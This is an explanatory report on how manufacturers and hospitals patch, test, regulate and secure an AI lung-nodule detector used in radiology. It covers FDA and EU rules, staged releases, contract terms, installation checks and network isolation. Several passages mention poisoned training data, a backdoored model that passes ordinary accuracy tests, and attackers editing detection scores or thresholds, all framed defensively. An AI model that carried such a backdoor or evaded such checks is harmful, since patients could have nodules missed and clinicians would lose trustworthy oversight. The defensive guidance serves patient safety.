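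A new submission would probably need full security documents too, because poisoned training data is a known security concern. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that the FDA looks mainly at such concerns rather than the type of change, although the premarket guidance gives an algorithm change as an example that may qualify for a shorter set of documents.

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. That is already longer than the 60 days a manufacturer has to fix an uncontrolled risk without reporting it. The manufacturer therefore has to protect patients before the new model is ready, either by telling hospitals to switch the detector off or by returning to older weights.

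The manufacturer can use the signed lists of training scans to check whether older weights are safe. If the poisoned scans arrived after the manufacturer trained release 12, it could combine that release's weights and settings with the current security fixes. This would mainly return the detector to its cleared specification, so the change might not need a new 510(k). The manufacturer would still have to run the regression test, because the old weights have never run with the new libraries.

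### What can a predetermined change control plan cover?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA authorise specific changes in advance. The manufacturer includes the plan in a marketing submission. The plan describes each change, sets out the methods for making and testing it, and assesses its risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

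Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists as a priority final guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

A plan for the nodule detector could let the manufacturer retrain the same networks on new chest CTs and release them if their performance on a locked test set stays within set limits. It could also cover retraining after removing unreliable scans. The manufacturer would have to include this retraining in the plan before any scans were found to be unreliable, because adding it later requires a new submission.

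Manufacturers can ship routine security patches without a submission, so these patches don't need a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A PCCP can't cover a change that the manufacturer didn't describe in it, such as a new network design, and it can't be used to change a nodule detector into a tool for diagnosing pneumonia. A manufacturer with a PCCP must still warn hospitals about a poisoned model already in use.

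The usual accuracy tests aren't enough to check a model retrained after poisoning, because a model with a backdoor can pass them. A good plan would also require the manufacturer to verify where the training scans came from, search for poisoned ones and test for any trigger it knows about.

### Would the answer be different in Europe?

In the EU, a manufacturer deals mainly with a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires the manufacturer to tell its notified body about plans for substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. If the notified body has certified the device's own technical documentation, changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use also need its approval.

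A separate test applies to devices still on sale under certificates from before the MDR. They lose their temporary permission if the manufacturer makes a significant change to their design or intended purpose. MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the national device authorities, generally treats security updates as not significant, but treats a change to an algorithm as significant. The manufacturer of an older nodule detector could patch the parser, but might need full MDR certification before releasing a retrained model.

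The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the manufacturer planned and the original assessment covered don't count, an exception similar to a PCCP. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one won't apply to devices before August 2028, if at all.

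| Change | United States | EU device rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser fix | Document and ship | Usually document and ship | Not a substantial modification |
| Library upgrade that shifts scores | Depends on the regression test | Depends on the effect on safety and performance | Probably not substantial if accuracy stays within the assessed limits |
| Retraining after poisoning | New 510(k), unless a PCCP covers it | Probably needs the notified body's review | Probably substantial, unless planned in advance |

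The EU has no direct equivalent of the FDA's 30-day and 60-day exemption. A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce the risk of a serious incident must report the correction to the authorities, normally before starting it.

### Getting the patch onto the server

An attacker could use the update to get in, because the hospital's server has to accept new software from outside. The server should check the signed manifest for release 18 before installing anything. It should install the new files beside the old ones, so that a power cut during the update doesn't leave it with a mix of old and new.

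The server then runs the known-answer scans. If they pass, it switches to release 18 and raises the lowest release number it will accept. If it raised that number before the test, it couldn't return to release 17 after a failure.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad patch. The manufacturer might start with one hospital, move to five after a day and reach the rest after three days. At the first hospital, the patched version could analyse the same scans as release 17 while radiologists see only the results from release 17. Engineers can then look for crashes, rejected scans and changed marks before the patched version affects any patients.

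A staged release is good at finding large problems but poor at finding small ones. Five hospitals that each perform 40 chest CTs a day produce 400 scans in two days. That is too few to detect a loss of 0.6 percentage points, so the regression test has to detect it before release.

Going back to release 17 would also bring back the flaw that release 18 fixed. The manufacturer should prepare a fallback version with the old weights, settings and numerical libraries but the patched parser. If release 18 misses nodules, hospitals can install the fallback as release 19 without becoming vulnerable again. If the new PyTorch version is the security fix but also causes the missed nodules, this isn't possible, and hospitals have to restrict access to the server or switch the detector off.

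The manufacturer also needs a record of what each hospital has installed, because sending a patch doesn't mean that anyone has installed it:

| Hospital | Installed release | Manifest digest matches? | Last report | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | Yes | Today | None |
| B | 17 | Yes | Today | Ask when it will install the patch |
| C | 17 | Yes | 41 days ago | Call; the server may be offline |
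| D | 18 | No | Today | Stop the detector and investigate |

The detector should also write its release number into every result it sends to the PACS. If the manufacturer later finds that release 18 missed nodules on one type of scanner, the hospital can search for the affected patients.

### How much testing is worth the delay?

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so the risk may rise on the day the patch comes out. Mandiant, Google's security-response company, examined 138 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2023. Of those first known to be attacked after a patch came out, more than half were attacked within a month, well before 60 days had passed.

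These figures cover only flaws that attackers used, and most published flaws have no known attacks. They also predate current AI tools, which helped a researcher find the DCMTK flaws and helped attackers take over a MONAI Label server. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they suggest that manufacturers shouldn't count on attackers being slow.

A bad patch can also do more harm than the flaw it fixes. Suppose 50 hospitals each scan 40 chests a day and one scan in five contains a nodule, for a total of 400 nodules a day. If a rushed patch makes the detector miss one more nodule in every hundred, that adds four missed nodules a day across all the hospitals, and perhaps nobody will notice for months. The memory flaws in DCMTK could only stop the detector at a hospital that someone attacked, and staff there would notice quickly.

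Hospitals often can't shorten the wait by patching the software themselves. Philips, for example, tells customers in its *Security Advisories* (2026) to make changes to its products, including operating-system patches, only through procedures it has tested and authorised. This protects patients from untested combinations of software, but it makes the manufacturer responsible for most of the delay.

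The manufacturer can avoid much of that delay. At one minute per scan, the 1,200-scan regression test takes 20 hours on one server or two hours on ten. Finding radiologists to review the changed marks, agreeing on the limits and writing the documents can take much longer, but it can arrange most of this before any flaw appears.

A week of testing seems reasonable for the DCMTK memory flaws if the server accepts connections only from the gateway in the meantime. For a flaw that lets an attacker edit scores, the manufacturer should warn hospitals on the first day, run the regression test overnight and start the staged release the next day. If no temporary protection works, hospitals should switch off the detector until the patch arrives, because radiologists can still read the scans on their own.

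## What must the hospital do, and what can it check for itself?

After the manufacturer releases a patch, the hospital usually has to schedule the installation, make a backup, test the new version and confirm that it is running. If the manufacturer takes 60 days to fix a flaw and the hospital takes another 45 to install the fix, the system stays vulnerable for 105 days, even though the manufacturer met its deadline.

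Po-Hao Chen of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine said in RSNA's *Radiology Departments Can Prevent and Respond to Cyberattacks* that hospitals can't take a computer system down to patch a security hole. This is a serious obstacle for the PACS but a much smaller one for the nodule detector, because radiologists can read scans without the detector for an hour. A hospital that puts both systems on the same quarterly maintenance schedule delays the detector's patches unnecessarily.

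The hospital generally can't fix the detector by updating a library itself. Philips allows only changes it has authorised, and other manufacturers have similar reasons to insist on this. DCMTK is compiled into `detector.bin`, so the IT department would need the source code to replace it. Even with the code, the new file would fail the integrity check and the detector would stop. Staff could perhaps replace OpenSSL in the container, but nobody would have tested the detector with the new version, and the manufacturer could refuse to support it. If the hospital supplies the operating system and GPU driver, it can patch them to versions the manufacturer has approved.

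### What the radiology societies recommend

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM have published two relevant documents. One is a white paper of cybersecurity guidelines by Chen and colleagues from August 2025. Four of its authors presented it at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it is meant to replace a 2019 document on the privacy and security of electronic medical information.

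Chen and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including locked equipment rooms, encryption, backups, firewalls and staff training. They also advise hospitals to disable unused ports, allow only approved programs to run, install security patches and set up response teams before an attack. For AI, they recommend encrypting data, making sure vendors comply with security requirements, and monitoring for adversarial threats, Radiology Business reports in *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity*. They also warn that an outside cloud or AI service can become a single point of failure, Hardner (2026) reports in *Mitigating Cyber Risk*.

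Hospital staff will struggle to monitor for adversarial threats because they can't inspect the model closely and can't see anything odd in a scan altered by a few Hounsfield units. They can more easily watch for missing results and unusual numbers of marks.

The 2026 document is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers the whole use of AI in a radiology practice. SIIM reports that the college's council has approved it. In the version put to the council, whose wording may differ from the final text, each practice should:

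- keep an inventory of its AI products, with the version, the routing rules and the test results for each;
- encrypt data, allow access only from approved networks and devices, and use multifactor authentication where feasible;
- keep auditable logs of the data that AI products read;
- train staff to work without AI, and schedule updates for quiet periods;
- decide who may take a product offline.

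The college calls its parameters educational tools and says they don't set a legal standard of care. This one is useful on organisation but covers little about attacks against the model. The council version doesn't mention an SBOM, signed model files or a deadline for installing patches. It also calls for extra training after every version change, which makes sense for a retrained model but could delay a patch that changes none of the marks. A short notice to radiologists should be enough for such a patch.

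### What buyers are asking for

A 2026 survey suggests that many hospitals already consider security when they buy devices. RunSafe Security (2026), which sells SBOM tools and software protection for devices, surveyed 551 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. It recruited them through Pollfish, an online survey platform, in March 2026, and all were involved in buying medical devices, according to TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive*.

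| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Consider an SBOM important or essential | 81% |
| Would not consider a device without one | 35% |
| Had rejected a device over security concerns | 56% (46% in 2025) |
| Use devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities | 44% |
| Use devices past the end of support | 28% |
| Had an attack or exploited vulnerability that involved devices | 24% |

The survey's online panel isn't a random sample of hospitals, and several respondents could work for the same hospital. The survey also covers all medical devices, not just imaging AI. RunSafe benefits if buyers want SBOMs and worry about unpatched devices, although that doesn't make the answers false.

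It is unclear which devices the 44% figure covers. RunSafe's announcement applies it to any device with a known, unpatched flaw, while TechTarget applies it to devices past the end of support. If TechTarget is right, the figure can't be a share of all respondents, because only 28% use such devices. It could be 44% of that group, or about 12% of the sample.

HealthExec's *Race tightens between cybersecurity pros in healthcare and cyber bad guys everywhere* presents the attack figure as a rise from 22% in 2025, but a two-point difference could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The increase in rejected purchases is probably too large to be due to chance.

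### Terms to agree before purchase

A hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract. These terms would cover the nodule detector:

| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| SBOM | A CycloneDX or SPDX file for every release, with VEX statements for new flaws |
| End of support | A date for the detector, and a commitment to support newer operating systems until then |
| Patch times | A maximum number of days for each level of risk, and a temporary protection in the meantime |
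| Model files | A signature that covers the weights, settings and program, and a way for the hospital to verify it |
| MDS2 | A completed form for the release on offer |
| Incidents | Prompt notice of a breach, and access to the vendor's logs |
| Patient images | No reuse for training or testing without a separate agreement, and a deletion date |

The MDS2 (Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security) is a standard questionnaire in which the manufacturer states, for example, whether a device encrypts stored data, keeps an audit log and lets the hospital install patches. Hospitals can use it to compare products. No outside party checks the answers, so the hospital should test the ones that matter most. The 2019 edition predates most concern about tampering with models, so the hospital has to ask separately whether the model's weights are digitally signed.

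A PDF of the SBOM is of little use, because software can't reliably match it against new advisories. The hospital also needs someone to read the alerts and the VEX statements.

The end-of-support date should be no earlier than the date the hospital expects to stop using the product. Release 17 runs on Ubuntu Server 24.04, whose standard security updates end in 2029. A hospital that buys the detector in 2026 and keeps it for seven years will need a newer operating system on which the manufacturer has tested the detector.

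Benoît Desjardins, who co-wrote the white paper, told Healthcare in Europe that contracts should require breach notification and let the hospital see vendor logs on request. Log access matters most when the vendor runs the detector in its own cloud, because the hospital would otherwise have no record of who opened its patients' scans.

The clause on patient images should cover the scans the detector processes every day as well as any scans formally exported for research. The hospital's privacy duties still apply if a vendor keeps these scans to improve its product. The American College of Radiology advises removing the 18 HIPAA identifiers from data used for testing or retraining whenever feasible, and signing a business associate agreement if identifiable data remains.

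A small hospital may not be able to negotiate all of this. It can join a larger group of buyers, or at least insist on the SBOM and the support date, which the manufacturer can easily provide. It also has to make sure departments don't bypass the purchasing process. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) describes how departments have often bought handheld ultrasound devices without a security review.

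### Tests at installation

Before radiologists rely on the detector, the hospital can run four tests with the manufacturer's engineer.

**Version and digest.** The detector reports its release number and manifest digest, and hospital staff compare them with values that the manufacturer sent through a separate channel. Staff should also calculate the digest themselves with an ordinary hashing tool, because a compromised detector could report a false one.

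The hospital can test the detector on old scans from each of its scanners, with a radiologist comparing the marks to the confirmed findings. If the scans contain 50 nodules and the detector marks 45, the result matches the manufacturer's 90% detection rate, but with so few nodules the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The test can therefore reveal a misconfigured scanner or a swapped label, but not a small loss of accuracy.

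The same scans become more useful after a patch, because staff can use them to check whether it changed the detector's results. If release 18 marks identical files differently from release 17, the hospital can ask why. Staff should not share the scans with the manufacturer, so that nobody can train the detector on them or adjust it to pass.

To test what happens when an integrity check fails, the engineer changes one byte of `thresholds.json` on a test copy of the server and restarts the detector. Hospital staff then check that the detector stops, the warning and the alerts appear, and scans still reach the PACS. The manufacturer should provide this test, because editing the file without the manufacturer's permission would break the rule about authorised changes.

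The hospital can test its connection restrictions by sending the detector a harmless scan from a computer that isn't on the approved list. If the detector accepts the scan, the restrictions aren't working.

### Networks and logs

The detector's server should be on its own section of the hospital network, behind a firewall that lets it receive scans from the gateway, send results to the PACS, send log entries to another machine and collect signed updates. The firewall should block everything else, including email, web browsing and incoming connections from the internet.

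DICOM programs identify themselves with a short name called an application entity title. Many systems accept connections only from listed names, but an intruder can copy a listed name. The firewall should therefore also restrict connections by network address. TLS certificates are more secure where the equipment supports them, because an intruder couldn't impersonate the gateway without its private key.

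The manufacturer's remote support account needs similar care. The hospital can keep it disabled except when an engineer needs it, and require multifactor authentication.

Logs help only if the hospital compares them. Each night, a program can count the scans the gateway sent, the scans the detector rejected and the results that reached the PACS. If the gateway sent 40 scans and the detector rejected 3, the PACS should have 37 results. This comparison would have revealed the 207 sets of results that network errors stopped in Pennsylvania.

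The hospital can also count the marks the detector makes each day. If it normally makes about 40, the count would usually vary by chance between about 27 and 53, or slightly more widely because some patients have several nodules. If someone raised the threshold to 0.95 and the count fell to 8, staff would notice the next morning. A fall to 38 would be within normal variation, so this check can't detect an attacker who keeps the change small.

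### Reading without AI

The detector may be unavailable because it has failed or because the whole hospital is offline. If only the detector has failed, radiologists keep reading from the PACS without its marks.

A ransomware attack is much harder to handle. James Whitfill, who also co-wrote the white paper, told Healthcare in Europe that the investigation alone may take at least a week. Radiologists can read scans on the scanner itself, but most scanners start deleting old images when their storage fills up. A CT scanner that produces 100 gigabytes a day and has 500 gigabytes free would run out of space in five days. Whitfill recommends adding storage and deciding in advance which systems to restore first.

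The hospital also has to decide what to do with the scans that the detector did not process. At 40 scans a day, a week without the detector leaves 280. Running them later could find a nodule that a radiologist overlooked, but the detector's marks would arrive after the reports were finished, so someone has to review them and contact patients if necessary. If nobody has time for that, the findings could sit unread in the PACS.

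### When there is no patch

A flaw may have no patch because the manufacturer is still working on it, or because the product is no longer supported. The hospital has three options:

| Option | What it means for the nodule detector | Clinical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Allow connections only to the gateway, PACS and log server; block remote support | Repairs take longer because an engineer has to visit |
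| Restrict | Stop using the affected function, such as analysing scans from other hospitals | Some patients' scans get no AI analysis |
| Switch off | Radiologists read every scan without marks | Some nodules that the marks would have revealed go unnoticed |

The best option depends on where the flaw is. Isolation works well if an attacker has to connect to the server directly. It protects much less against a flaw in the decompression library, because a malicious scan arrives through the permitted connection. In that case, the hospital could restrict the detector to uncompressed scans from its own scanners, if the manufacturer supports that setting.

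The hospital can roughly estimate how many more nodules would be missed if it switched off the detector. Suppose it scans eight patients with nodules a day, radiologists alone would miss a nodule in 10% of them, and the detector's marks would prevent half of those misses. Switching it off would then cause about 0.4 extra misses a day, or 12 in a month. Most nodules are harmless, but a few of the 12 could be cancers. Switching off is therefore hard to justify for a flaw that can only crash the server, but easier to justify for one that lets an intruder edit every score without anyone noticing.

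Before switching off a stroke alert, the hospital needs another way to bring urgent scans to a doctor's attention.

Advice on unsupported devices differs. *Cybersecurity in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, recommends disabling systems that nobody can update. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* recommends separating such devices on the network, monitoring them and limiting access. Either can be right, depending on whether the hospital can do without the device. A hospital can't switch off its only CT scanner just because the operating system is old, but it can manage without a detector that only assists radiologists. Isolation also becomes less adequate every year as new flaws appear, so an unsupported detector needs a fixed removal date.

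### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals train their own models or adapt existing ones. The scans then never leave the hospital, and its engineers can fix a flaw without waiting for a manufacturer. But the hospital takes on all the developer's security work, including protecting the stored training data, checking downloaded weights, signing releases, tracking flaws in PyTorch and MONAI, and testing each patch.

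A hospital that builds a model for its own patients doesn't usually seek the FDA's permission to market it, so in most cases the FDA doesn't review the model and Section 524B generally doesn't apply. Under certain conditions, EU law exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself from much of the MDR, but the relevant requirements in Annex I still apply, including those on information security.

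The American College of Radiology recommends additional oversight for models that the FDA doesn't regulate, such as more monitoring and extra review by legal and privacy staff. Legal and privacy reviews are unlikely to find a malicious pickle file. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues warn in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (2023) that radiologists may lack the awareness or training that AI security requires, so the project also needs a security engineer.

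Adapting a commercial product raises the same problem. If the hospital retrained the nodule detector on its own scans, the new weights would fail the manufacturer's signature check. To use them, the hospital would have to replace the check with its own, and the manufacturer's test results and patches might no longer apply. Adjusting the threshold within the range the manufacturer allows is much safer.

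Staff turnover may be the greatest practical risk. A research fellow can build a useful model in a year and then leave, and the server keeps running with libraries nobody updates. The MONAI Label server that attackers took over in 2026 belonged to a university. A hospital that can't name the person who will patch its model next year should keep that model on an isolated research server, where its results don't affect patient care.
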